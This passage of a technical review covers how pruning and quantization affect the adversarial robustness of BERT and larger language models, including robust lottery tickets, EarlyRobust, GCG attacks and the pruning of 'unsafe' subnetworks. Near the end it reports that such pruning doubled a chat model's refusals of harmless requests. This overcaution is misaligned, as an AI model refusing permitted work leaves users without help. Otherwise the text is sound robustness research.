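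The distilled 6-layer models were slightly less robust than dense BERT, but more robust than a model made by keeping only BERT's first six layers. Distillation may therefore offset some of the damage from removing layers. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (Rai, Pal and Awekar, 2024) likewise found that five compressed versions of BERT-large differed from the original and from one another in their vulnerability to attack.

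Post-training quantization had by far the largest effect, raising accuracy under attack to 40.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularization, which limits overfitting. But the gain disappeared after further fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that rounding distorts the small changes in confidence that TextFooler uses to choose which words to replace, so the attack may miss replacements that would work. The average number of queries also barely rose, although TextFooler normally keeps trying words when it fails to flip a label. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by attacking the dense model and testing the resulting altered sentences on the quantized one.

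Xu and colleagues also measured "label loyalty", the share of inputs on which a compressed model gives the same label as the original. It was 87.8% for the model pruned without retraining, so pruning had changed about one answer in eight. Accuracy fell by only 3.6 points because some wrong answers had become right.

### Sentences that break shortcuts

Du and colleagues tested pruned BERT models on fixed sets of examples on which common shortcuts fail, rather than using an attack algorithm. One of these sets, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs of sentences that have many words in common. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The lawyer was thanked by the judge", but a model that only compares words may conclude that it does. They removed the smallest weights during five epochs of fine-tuning and averaged the results of three runs. They trained on MNLI, on QQP and on the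 fact-checking task FEVER.

| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER without shortcuts | QQP | PAWS (question pairs with shared words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 47.2 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 46.6 |
| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 90.2 | 45.9 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 45.4 |

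On HANS, the dense model scored 9.8 points above the 50% expected from guessing. At 20% sparsity, it had lost almost half of that lead, while its clean accuracy had slightly improved. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads had a similar effect, leaving HANS accuracy between 53.7% and 55.5% and clean accuracy unchanged. The losses on the other two tasks were much smaller. The first shortcut-free FEVER set has only 712 examples, so the 1.7-point drop at 40% sparsity is about 12 examples.

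To compare models with different clean accuracy, Du and colleagues defined the relative bias

$$F_{\text{bias}}=\frac{(A'_{\text{clean}}-A'_{\text{hard}})/A'_{\text{clean}}}{(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{hard}})/A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A'$ is the compressed model's accuracy, $A$ is the dense model's, and "hard" refers to the shortcut-breaking set. At 40% sparsity on MNLI, the proportional drop is 34.9% for the pruned model and 29.0% for the dense one, so $F_{\text{bias}}$ is 1.20. The measure can mislead at high sparsity. Between 60% and 70%, it improves from 1.27 to 1.25 although HANS accuracy falls, because clean accuracy falls too.

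Distilled models did worse than pruned ones. DistilBERT scored 51.2% on HANS, while a pruned model with about the same number of weights scored 54.7%. Du and colleagues conclude that compression itself is largely responsible, because distilled models had a higher bias than small models made without distillation. But one of those small models, BERT's first six layers, had an average bias of 1.155, compared with 1.159 for DistilBERT. This difference is too small to separate the effect of distillation from that of having fewer layers.

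Du and colleagues looked more directly for overfitting to shortcuts by using an existing split of MNLI into easy examples, which a classifier can label from the second sentence alone, and hard ones. At 40% sparsity, the pruned model scored 91.0% on easy examples and 74.9% on hard ones. The gap grew from 16.1 points there to 22.7 points at 85% sparsity. This fits the shortcut explanation, but some of the increase may reflect poor training, since Du and colleagues stopped their main experiments at 70% sparsity because training became unstable beyond that.

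Their remedy makes the pruned model less confident on easy examples. They first prune BERT to five sparsities between 20% and 85% and record how much the loss on each training example varies among the resulting models. Examples with a stable loss count as easy, a rule that agrees with the existing division 82.8% of the time. Each example then gets a difficulty $d$ between a minimum, 0.5 for MNLI, and 1. The method replaces the dense model's probabilities $p_j$ with

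$$s_j=\frac{p_j^{\,d}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,d}}$$

and trains the pruned model mainly to match these. If the dense model gives the three MNLI labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the easiest example gets targets of about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, while the hardest keeps the original values.

At 40% sparsity, the method raised HANS accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, close to the dense model's 59.8%, without lowering clean accuracy. Ordinary distillation alone reached 56.2%, so it accounts for over a third of the gain. The accuracy gap between easy and hard examples shrank by 1.7 points, but 0.7 of that came from lower accuracy on the easy ones. On the first shortcut-free FEVER set, the pruned model reached 61.9%, better than the ordinary dense model's 58.9%. The method may therefore improve any model, not just repair damage from pruning. Du and colleagues don't report results for a dense model trained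 the same way, which would be the right comparison.

### The multilingual exception

In *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022), Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues found no such damage. They trained a multilingual version of BERT to mark the names of people, places and organizations in 40 languages, and removed small weights during fine-tuning. For testing, they randomly replaced names with others of the same type, so that "It is found in Peru" became "It is found in Carbon Cliff, Illinois". The table shows F1 averaged over all languages. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed names and false ones.

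| Sparsity | Original names, embeddings kept | Swapped names, embeddings kept | Original names, embeddings pruned | Swapped names, embeddings pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.880 | 0.018 | 0.880 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.883 | 0.729 | 0.881 | 0.005 |
| 70% | 0.876 | 0.718 | 0.874 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.849 | 0.703 | 0.834 | 0.021 |
| 98% | 0.762 | 0.627 | 0.711 | 0.038 |

Ogueji and colleagues conclude that the dense model overfits to typical names and that pruning corrects this, as long as the embeddings stay intact. But the jump from 0.018 to 0.729 is weak evidence that pruning improves robustness, because the dense model's score is suspiciously low. Even a model that had memorized many names should recognize some new ones, especially with clues from the surrounding sentences. A fault in the evaluation, such as labels misaligned with the words, could also produce a score near zero.

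Comparisons among the pruned models do not depend on the dense score. With the embeddings kept, the multilingual models' score on swapped names stayed at 82% to 83% of their score on original names at every sparsity from 50% to 98%. But when Ogueji and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ten languages, this share fell from 85% at 50% sparsity to 47% at 98%. For English alone, it fell from 84% to 60%. Heavy pruning made the single-language models more fragile, and training on many languages seems to have prevented this.

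The averages also hide differences between languages. Moderate pruning slightly improved clean scores in 26 of the 40 languages, including some with only 100 training sentences. But at 98% sparsity, the score for Thai fell from 0.81 to 0.43 even with the embeddings kept.

### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments altered their inputs in different ways. TextFooler searches for a change that makes the particular model give a wrong answer, HANS targets one known shortcut, and random name swaps don't target any specific weakness. A pruned model could handle random changes better and still fail more often on targeted ones. The tasks also differ, because a model can count shared words as a shortcut when comparing two sentences, but this hardly helps it find names.

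In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, retraining reversed the direction of pruning's effect on robustness. Du and colleagues also trained while pruning, and they found a loss of robustness. But Ogueji and colleagues trained while pruning too, so retraining alone cannot explain why the studies disagree.

Measured as a share of the whole model, the sparsities in these studies overlap more than their nominal values do. Removing 45% of BERT's heads removes only about 12% of its weights. In the multilingual model, embeddings make up more than half of the 177 million weights, so 98% sparsity in the remaining weights removes just under half of the model. Du and colleagues tested sparsities from 20% to 70%, and their parameter counts fall in proportion to the whole of BERT, which suggests that they pruned the embeddings too. If so, damage to the embeddings might explain part of the loss on HANS.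 Researchers could check this by pruning BERT with and without its embeddings and running all three tests on the same models.

Experiments on images are also inconclusive. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that heavy pruning makes image classifiers more sensitive to corrupted and unusual pictures. According to *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, a model pruned to a well-chosen sparsity can match the dense model on robustness as well as accuracy, although pruning affects performance on some kinds of unfamiliar data more than others.

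### Generative models

Most of the evidence on pruning models that write text concerns perplexity. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model sharply raises perplexity beyond 60% sparsity. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that as sparsity increased from 10% to 60%, perplexity rose from 31.5 to 73.7 on tweets in African American English and from 21.6 to 43.5 on tweets in white-aligned English, which widened the gap between the dialects. Of the three types of text, Wikipedia had the lowest perplexity at 10% sparsity but the increase by the largest factor, from 5.4 to 13.5.

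Typing errors also remain a problem for dense models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. Tests of whether pruning makes this worse are hard to find, but some exist for quantization. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) applied 15 kinds of random character and word changes and found that 4-bit models were as robust as the originals. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested deliberate attacks on 12 code-writing models and found the quantized version more robust in 51.6% of comparisons and the original in 42.9%. Neither result resembles the fivefold gain that Xu and colleagues measured on BERT. They also can't replace a test of pruning, because rounding a weight keeps most of its value while pruning removes it.

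## Learning which weights to keep while the model is under attack

A weight that adds nothing to clean accuracy may still change how a model responds to an altered sentence. Pruning rules based on clean accuracy leave that effect to chance. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, instead attacked BERT while they were choosing which weights to keep. Their procedure has five steps:

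1. Fine-tune BERT on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Hold its weights fixed and learn a mask over them for 20 epochs, using inputs altered to raise the loss.
3. Remove the weights that received the lowest scores in the search.
4. Return the remaining weights to their pre-trained values.
5. Fine-tune this ticket for three epochs on ordinary examples.

Only step 2 uses altered inputs. The later steps keep nothing from the search except the list of weights to leave out. If the final model is more robust than an equally sparse model with a different list, the list must be the reason.

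### Masks that gradient descent can adjust

The most direct way to make a network sparse is to add a fixed penalty to the training loss for each non-zero weight. This is called an $L_0$ penalty, because the number of non-zero weights is the $L_0$ norm. The more common $L_1$ penalty uses the sum of the weights' absolute values, which also produces zeros but shrinks the remaining weights. The $L_0$ penalty does not shrink them, because it is the same for a weight of 0.01 as for a weight of 10. However, the $L_0$ norm is hard to minimize, because $n$ weights have $2^n$ possible masks and the norm changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

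Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by multiplying each weight by a random gate $m$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a number, $\log\alpha$, that makes the gate more or less likely to be open:

$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad m=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big).$$

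Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the gate's values concentrate near 0 and 1. For example, with $\log\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for $u$ give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1.

The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Without this step, a gate could come close to zero but never reach it. The resulting distribution is called hard concrete, after the smooth "concrete" distribution that $s$ follows. When a gate's value is strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in $\log\alpha$ changes it slightly, so the loss has a gradient.

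The penalty also becomes smooth, because it now charges for the probability that each gate is open at all. Zheng and colleagues average this over all the gates:

$$R(m)=\frac{1}{|m|}\sum_i \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha_i-\beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right).$$

After training, the random draw is no longer needed, and the gate has the fixed value $\min(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)-0.1))$. The table gives this value for three choices of $\log\alpha$. Its last column gives the probability that the gate is open during training if $\beta$ is 0.5.

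| $\log\alpha$ | Sigmoid | After stretching | Final gate | Chance of being open in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.043 | 1 | 98.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76.8% |
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 | 14.2% |

The final gate is exactly 1 when $\log\alpha$ is above about 2.4 and exactly 0 when it is below about −2.4. A weight whose final gate is 0 can still be active in some training steps, so the search can bring it back if it proves useful.

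### The search under attack

To find robust tickets, Zheng and colleagues solve

$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta;\,m\odot\theta),\,y\big)\Big]+\lambda R(m).$$

This is the adversarial training problem, except that the outer minimization adjusts the mask $m$ instead of the weights $\theta$. The inner attack uses FreeLB, with five steps per update on the three main datasets. The paper defines the attack with a limit on the size of $\delta$, but its experiments use no limit.

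The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily keeping a weight is penalized. With $\lambda=0.5$, closing a further 10% of the gates lowers the penalty by 0.05, so it reduces the sum of loss and penalty as long as the loss under attack rises by less than 0.05. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, more than 90% of the gates ended very close to 0 or 1.

Zheng and colleagues rank the weights by $\log\alpha$, rather than using the final gates directly, and remove as many of the lowest-ranked weights as they want. One search therefore gives a ticket at every sparsity, unlike iterative magnitude pruning. Each weight has its own gate, so the pruning is unstructured. Louizos and colleagues also describe a structured version, in which all the weights of a neuron share one gate, but Zheng and colleagues found that unstructured pruning worked better.

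### How robust the tickets are

The table compares a robust ticket with dense BERT and two other tickets of the same sparsity (20% on IMDB, 40% on AG News and 30% on SST-2). Iterative magnitude pruning produced the accuracy-only ticket. The random ticket has the same number of weights in each layer as the robust one, but in random positions. InfoBERT is a defence for dense models that adds terms from information theory to the training loss. "Attacked" means accuracy under TextFooler, and all figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

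| Model | IMDB clean | IMDB attacked | AG News clean | AG News attacked | SST-2 clean | SST-2 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 94.1 | 12.2 | 94.7 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy-only ticket | 94.0 | 7.2 | 93.7 | 11.0 | 92.1 | 4.1 |
| Random ticket | 93.1 | 7.4 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 83.2 | 2.4 |
| Dense, FreeLB | 94.8 | 27.2 | 95.2 | 24.3 | 91.6 | 14.4 |
| Dense, InfoBERT | 95.2 | 32.4 | 94.4 | 25.1 | 92.1 | 18.3 |
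| Robust ticket | 93.8 | 55.6 | 94.9 | 28.5 | 90.9 | 26.7 |

On IMDB, the robust ticket gained 43 points of accuracy under attack and lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy. On SST-2, it gained 22 points and lost 1.1. The accuracy-only ticket was slightly less robust than dense BERT on all three datasets, so removing this many weights does not by itself improve robustness. The random ticket had the same number of weights removed from each layer as the robust ticket but did worse than dense BERT, so removing the right number from each layer is not enough either.

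The IMDB result also holds for other attacks. Accuracy rose from 7.8% to 55.2% under BERT-Attack, and from 25.8% to 57.6% under TextBugger, which includes misspellings. The gains over adversarially trained dense models were less consistent on the other datasets. For example, on SST-2 under TextBugger, the robust ticket had 42.1% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for FreeLB.

Zheng and colleagues also tested tasks that compare two pieces of text, all at 30% sparsity. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 18.4% on MNLI and from 24.8% to 47.2% on QQP, while clean accuracy changed by less than half a point. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy under attack rose from 4.7% to 17.0%, only slightly better than InfoBERT's 16.4%.

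Two choices in the experiment favour the robust tickets. Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10% to 90%, reported results at the sparsity where the robust ticket was most robust, and gave the accuracy-only ticket the same sparsity. These choices cannot explain the 48-point gap on IMDB, but they may account for part of the smaller gaps.

The ticket search set no limit on the attack, so FreeLB++, which also sets none, would be a fairer dense baseline. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler by 35 points on IMDB and 32 points on AG News, while the robust tickets gained 43 and 14 points. The attacks had different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a dense model could do at least as well on AG News.

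### What the mask contributes

Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed or changed. Of the first two variants below, one replaces mask learning with iterative magnitude pruning, and the other learns the mask without altered inputs. The remaining variants test whether the ticket's robustness comes from its pre-trained weights or from its structure, meaning which positions are empty.

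| Variant | IMDB clean | IMDB attacked | AG News clean | AG News attacked | SST-2 clean | SST-2 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ticket | 93.8 | 55.6 | 94.9 | 28.5 | 90.9 | 26.7 |
| Magnitude pruning instead of mask learning | 94.0 | 15.1 | 94.2 | 16.1 | 92.2 | 6.2 |
| Mask learned without attacks | 93.4 | 5.4 | 94.5 | 8.8 | 91.2 | 3.5 |
| Ticket with random starting weights | 87.9 | 0.2 | 92.4 | 0.4 | 83.1 | 2.1 |
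| Full network, non-ticket weights randomized | 93.7 | 13.4 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 92.0 | 15.7 |
| The same, trained for 10 epochs | 93.6 | 18.6 | 94.8 | 24.6 | 91.9 | 27.5 |

Learning the mask without attacks removed the whole benefit, although clean accuracy hardly changed. Magnitude pruning kept little of the benefit. If fine-tuning barely changes BERT's weights, as *Sparsity May Cry* suggested, nearly the same weights are smallest with or without attacks, so pruning by size cannot use information from the attacks.

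The ticket also needs its pre-trained weights. With random starting weights, it lost almost all its robustness on every dataset, even on AG News, where it still classified 92.4% of clean items correctly. This fits the hypothesis that knowledge from pre-training protects a model against synonym swaps.

In the last two variants, Zheng and colleagues kept the pre-trained values of the ticket's weights, gave the other weights new random values and trained the full network. On SST-2, this dense network reached 91.9% clean accuracy and 27.5% accuracy under attack after ten epochs, slightly better than the ticket on both measures. Erasing the pre-trained values that the search had rejected was therefore enough to match the ticket on SST-2, without making the network sparse.

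Longer training may also have helped, since the ticket was trained for only three epochs and the study gives no result for an ordinary BERT trained for ten. But longer training cannot be the whole explanation, because after three epochs the partly randomized network already scored 15.7% under attack, compared with 5.0% for ordinary BERT.

On IMDB, the same network reached only 18.6% under attack, compared with the ticket's 55.6%. Its gain over dense BERT was 15% of the ticket's gain, compared with 71% on AG News and slightly more than 100% on SST-2. So the empty positions mattered greatly on IMDB but not at all on SST-2. Fine-tuning on IMDB may use the randomized weights to relearn the fragile patterns that the search had removed, which a mask prevents by holding those weights at zero. Researchers could test this by freezing the randomized weights and checking whether the network becomes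 robust.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that some pre-trained weights contribute nothing to accuracy but harm robustness. The controls support this conclusion for SST-2 and, less strongly, for AG News. For IMDB, the controls suggest instead that some weights do harm when fine-tuning can use them, whatever values they start with.

### A mask can learn a task

Choosing which of a model's millions of weights to remove is itself a powerful kind of training, so the resulting list, called a mask, can carry much of what a model learned under attack. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, describe earlier work in which a mask over BERT's unchanged pre-trained weights did as well as fine-tuning the whole model. In their own experiments, they looked for masks that make BERT rely less on shortcuts, but they did not attack the model.

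They first train a simple "bias model" that sees only the shortcut, such as how many words two sentences share. Its probabilities $p_b$ then enter the loss of the main model, whose own probabilities are $p_m$:

$$L=-\log\big[\mathrm{softmax}(\log p_m+\log p_b)\big]_{y}.$$

The softmax multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 0.11 if the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. Examples on which the shortcut fails therefore have much more influence on the mask than examples it already solves.

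With this loss, Liu and colleagues found subnetworks at 20% to 70% sparsity that kept at least 95% of dense BERT's ordinary performance and did better on HANS and the other shortcut-breaking sets. Some came from a BERT that had been fine-tuned normally and relied on shortcuts. Finding them only required removing weights without changing the rest, so the less biased solution was already in the network. At 90% sparsity, performance was poor.

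They learned their masks with the straight-through estimator, which rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 when the model makes a prediction but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. Zheng and colleagues had rejected this method because it gives biased gradients. Its success here suggests that hard concrete gates may not be essential, although nobody has shown that it also finds tickets that withstand attacks.

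Even pruning with the ordinary loss slightly improved results on HANS and PAWS, but Du and colleagues measured declines. Liu and colleagues trained their subnetworks for longer and left BERT's embeddings dense, whereas Du and colleagues probably pruned them. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Robustness rises, falls and disappears

Since one search ranks every weight, Zheng and colleagues could follow a ticket's robustness as they removed more of the network. Clean accuracy fell slowly throughout. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold, then declined but stayed above that of a ticket chosen for accuracy alone. At very high sparsity, the two kinds of ticket became equally fragile.

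The first two phases match the rise and fall in the linear classifier worked out earlier. The last phase occurs because the network needs all of its few remaining weights to classify even clean text, so the search can no longer choose among them for robustness.

The best place to prune depended on the task. Zheng and colleagues removed a larger share of the weights from the upper layers than from the lower ones on IMDB, AG News and SST-2, but pruned the layers more evenly on the tasks that compare two texts. They suggest that this reflects how BERT stores surface features in its lower layers and meaning in its upper ones.

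### EarlyRobust: stopping the search early

Finding a robust ticket takes 20 epochs of adversarial training, and the resulting ticket runs no faster than dense BERT on ordinary hardware. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with a method called EarlyRobust. The method removes whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and it ends the search as soon as the choice of which ones to keep stops changing.

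EarlyRobust multiplies the output of each head and each neuron by a coefficient $c$. It then trains the coefficients and the weights together on altered inputs:

$$\min_{\theta,\,c}\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,c)+\lambda_H\lVert c_H\rVert_1+\lambda_F\lVert c_F\rVert_1 .$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under attack, again computed with FreeLB, and $c_H$ and $c_F$ are the coefficients of the heads and neurons. The $L_1$ penalty pushes all the coefficients towards zero, and those that matter little for the loss end up smallest. $L_1$ is unattractive for weights because it shrinks them, but shrinking does no harm here because the coefficients are only used to rank the heads and neurons.

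Every 0.05 epochs, Xi and colleagues compute masks marking which heads and neurons they would remove if they stopped at that point. They then calculate the share of positions at which each mask differs from the previous one. The search ends when this share has been below 0.1 for both heads and neurons five times in a row. The masks typically settled after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs, long before the weights did.

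The mask can still be changing somewhat when it meets the threshold. BERT has 144 heads, and the method removes 24 of them. Two masks that each removed 24 heads at random would differ at about 28% of positions. A difference just below 10% means up to seven of the 24 removed heads changed between one check and the next. Even so, Xi and colleagues found that robustness stopped improving once they lowered the threshold to about 0.1.

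They then remove the lowest-ranked parts. The ranking covers all layers together, so one layer can lose far more than another, but every layer keeps at least one head. Finally, they reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and apply ordinary fine-tuning for ten epochs.

The table gives results under TextFooler. Speed is relative to PGD training and includes the search, and the weight counts exclude the embeddings. EarlyBERT uses the same kind of early search without attacks.

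| Method | Speed on IMDB | Weights on IMDB | IMDB clean | IMDB attacked | SST-2 attacked | AG News attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.4 | 85M | 92.05 | 11.8 | 17.9 | 28.6 |
| EarlyBERT | 15.6 | 58M | 91.9 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 32.8 |
| Dense, PGD | 1.0 | 85M | 93.2 | 30.2 | 18.1 | 36.8 |
| Dense, FreeLB | 1.2 | 85M | 93.2 | 35.0 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| Dense, InfoBERT | 0.3 | 85M | 93.3 | 49.6 | 18.3 | 33.8 |
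| Robust ticket | 0.4 | 68M | 91.8 | 58.6 | 28.6 | 35.2 |
| EarlyRobust | 12.6 | 58M | 91.8 | 63.8 | 28.8 | 41.0 |

On IMDB, EarlyRobust had the highest accuracy under attack and trained 12.6 times as fast as PGD. It was also faster than ordinary fine-tuning of the dense model, because most of its training time is spent fine-tuning a network that is a third smaller. The robust tickets of Zheng and colleagues took about 30 times as long to produce and were slightly less robust.

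EarlyRobust had slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary BERT on IMDB (by 0.25 points) and AG News (by 0.2 points), but higher clean accuracy on SST-2 (92.8%, compared with 92.2%). On IMDB, its clean accuracy was 1.4 points below that of dense models trained by PGD or FreeLB. It was also not always the most robust. FreeLB did slightly better against all three attacks on SST-2, and PGD scored 56.4% against TextBugger on AG News, compared with 50.0% for EarlyRobust.

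These results also support the earlier finding about robust tickets, but they are not an independent replication, because all four of Xi's co-authors had worked on that study. The dense baselines differ considerably between the two papers. Ordinary BERT on SST-2 scores 17.9% under attack in this paper and 5.0% in the earlier one.

### Where EarlyRobust prunes

Xi and colleagues also compared their method, which ranks parts across all layers, with one that removes the same share from every layer. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

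| Ranking | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons both within each layer | 1.2 | 11.7 | 36.8 |
| Heads across layers, neurons within each layer | 35.4 | 12.0 | 38.4 |
| Heads within each layer, neurons across layers | 56.0 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| Heads and neurons both across layers | 63.8 | 28.8 | 41.0 |

On IMDB, the ticket pruned evenly in every layer was less robust than ordinary BERT, even though it had as many heads and neurons as the most robust ticket. The difference didn't show in clean accuracy, which was between 91.4% and 91.7% for all four tickets. The method for ranking neurons affected robustness more than the method for ranking heads.

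The patterns the search found help explain this. On SST-2, the best ticket kept between 84% and 94% of the neurons in each of the first seven layers but only 14% in the last. On IMDB, it kept 35% of the neurons in the first layer and 74% in the eighth. Pruning every layer equally would undo both patterns. On AG News, the share of neurons kept in each layer ranged only from 56% to 90%, and equal pruning did little harm.

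On IMDB, EarlyRobust removed most neurons near the bottom of the network, whereas the tickets of Zheng and colleagues had lost more weights near the top. Since both were robust, a dense BERT apparently contains several different robust subnetworks for the same task, and neither pattern can reliably show where its fragile knowledge lies.

Other controls repeated those of the earlier study. When the search ran without attacks, accuracy under attack fell from 63.8% to 6.4% on IMDB and from 28.8% to 13.9% on SST-2. On AG News, it was still 31.0%, slightly above ordinary BERT, so part of the gain there came from choosing a good structure of any kind. Without the $L_1$ penalty, clean accuracy on IMDB fell to 87.5% and accuracy under attack fell to 31.2%.

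Xi and colleagues also trained the full network with the non-ticket weights randomized. On AG News, it scored 36.6% under attack, about two-thirds of the way from ordinary BERT to the ticket. On IMDB, it scored 4.0%, so removing those weights again proved essential. On SST-2, it scored 20.0%, well below the ticket's 28.8%, and its clean accuracy fell to 88.4%, so the earlier surprising result did not recur. The conclusion that sparsity is unnecessary on SST-2 therefore rests on one experiment with unstructured masks. Randomizing whole heads and neurons may do more damage than randomizing scattered weights.

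EarlyRobust works best at moderate sparsity. As Xi and colleagues removed more heads and neurons, robustness first rose and then fell sharply, while clean accuracy declined gradually. They recommend removing between a sixth and a quarter of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, and they name the sharp fall as a limitation of the method. EarlyRobust therefore cannot shrink BERT to a tenth of its size and keep the robustness.

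### Larger and generative models

Both methods have to repeat the search for every task. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), one remedy is the "double-win" ticket, which comes from a robustly pre-trained network and can transfer to several tasks while staying accurate and robust. The search is also harder to run on large models. Hard concrete masks need one trainable number per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion of them, and each update would take several passes through the model. Tests of the complete procedure on models of this size are hard to find, but two studies from 2026 use parts of it.

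He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained classifiers built on language models with 1.4 to 8 billion weights. They used latent adversarial training, which alters the activations inside the model instead of the word embeddings. Finding those alterations takes about two-thirds of the computation, so they find them on a pruned copy of the model and then use them to train the full one. Their score for neuron $j$ in layer $l$ is

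$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|a^{(l)}_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a^{(l)}_{t,j}}\right|,$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$. A neuron scores highly if it is active and if the loss is sensitive to its activity.

He and colleagues tested the classifiers with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the end of the text. The table shows its success rate against the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, on IMDB. In every case, they attacked the full model after training.

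| Feed-forward neurons removed from the copy | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 25%, lowest scores | 33 |
| 25%, at random | 95 |
| 50%, lowest scores | 89 |
| 75%, lowest scores | 95 |

As with robust tickets, the choice of neurons mattered more than their number, and the benefit disappeared between moderate and high sparsity. The copy that worked kept most of its neurons in the early and middle layers. Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the computation per training step by about 20%.

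However, this experiment doesn't measure a ticket's robustness, because the pruned copy only has to be vulnerable in the same directions as the full model and is used only during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the complete method reduced GCG's success from 97% to 15% and left clean accuracy at 98%, but the resulting model is dense. The study shows that a sparse part of a large model can reproduce the model's weaknesses, but leaves open whether some other part would be free of them.

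In the second study, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), Si, Li and colleagues do deploy the pruned model. They apply the lottery ticket idea to chat models with 7 to 23 billion weights, supposing that these models contain "unsafe tickets", subnetworks that produce harmful answers and survive safety training. To find them, they score each weight by its size and the activity of its inputs, once while the model writes unsafe answers and once while it writes safe ones. They then remove the weights with the highest ratio of unsafe to safe score, without an adversarial loss, a reset or any further training.

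Removing about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights reduced the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely from 22.8% to 1.17%. Its general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10, and the share of harmless requests that it refused rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. Some of the safety gain therefore comes from the model refusing more requests overall.

Where the weights were removed again strongly affected the results. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights evenly in a single pass, usefulness fell sharply to 2.70, and 11.2% of the answers to harmful requests were still unsafe. A search that repeatedly removed 10% of the weights from one weight matrix at a time gave a better result. In Mistral-7B, it selected 27 matrices, each either the output matrix of an attention block or the second matrix of a feed-forward block.

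## Pruning a finished model by copying each layer's output

Post-training pruning avoids the adversarial search that finding robust tickets requires. It uses a few hundred sample inputs, called calibration data, to remove weights from a trained model while changing each layer's output as little as possible. This aim doesn't favour robustness, since a perfect copy of a fragile model is just as fragile. But when Li and colleagues pruned BERT this way in *Towards Robust Pruning*, the sparse model often withstood attacks better than the dense original.

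### The reconstruction problem

Suppose an engineer runs the calibration data through the dense model and records the inputs $X$ to one layer, with a column for each token. The layer's output is $WX$. Pruning the layer then means finding a sparse matrix $\widehat W$ that solves

$$\min_{\widehat W}\;\lVert WX-\widehat WX\rVert^2\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero weights in } \widehat W.$$

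Choosing the mask and the values of the remaining weights together is NP-hard, so exact solutions are unrealistic for large layers (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023, *SparseGPT*). Practical methods approximate the solution, often by removing one weight at a time.

The usual rule for this comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method from the early 1990s. Each row $w$ of the matrix produces one output, so the rows are separate problems. The rule uses the matrix $H=XX^{\top}$, which records how large each input is and how far the inputs rise and fall together. Up to a factor of 2, this is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. If weight $m$ goes and the others adjust as well as they can, the error and the adjustment are

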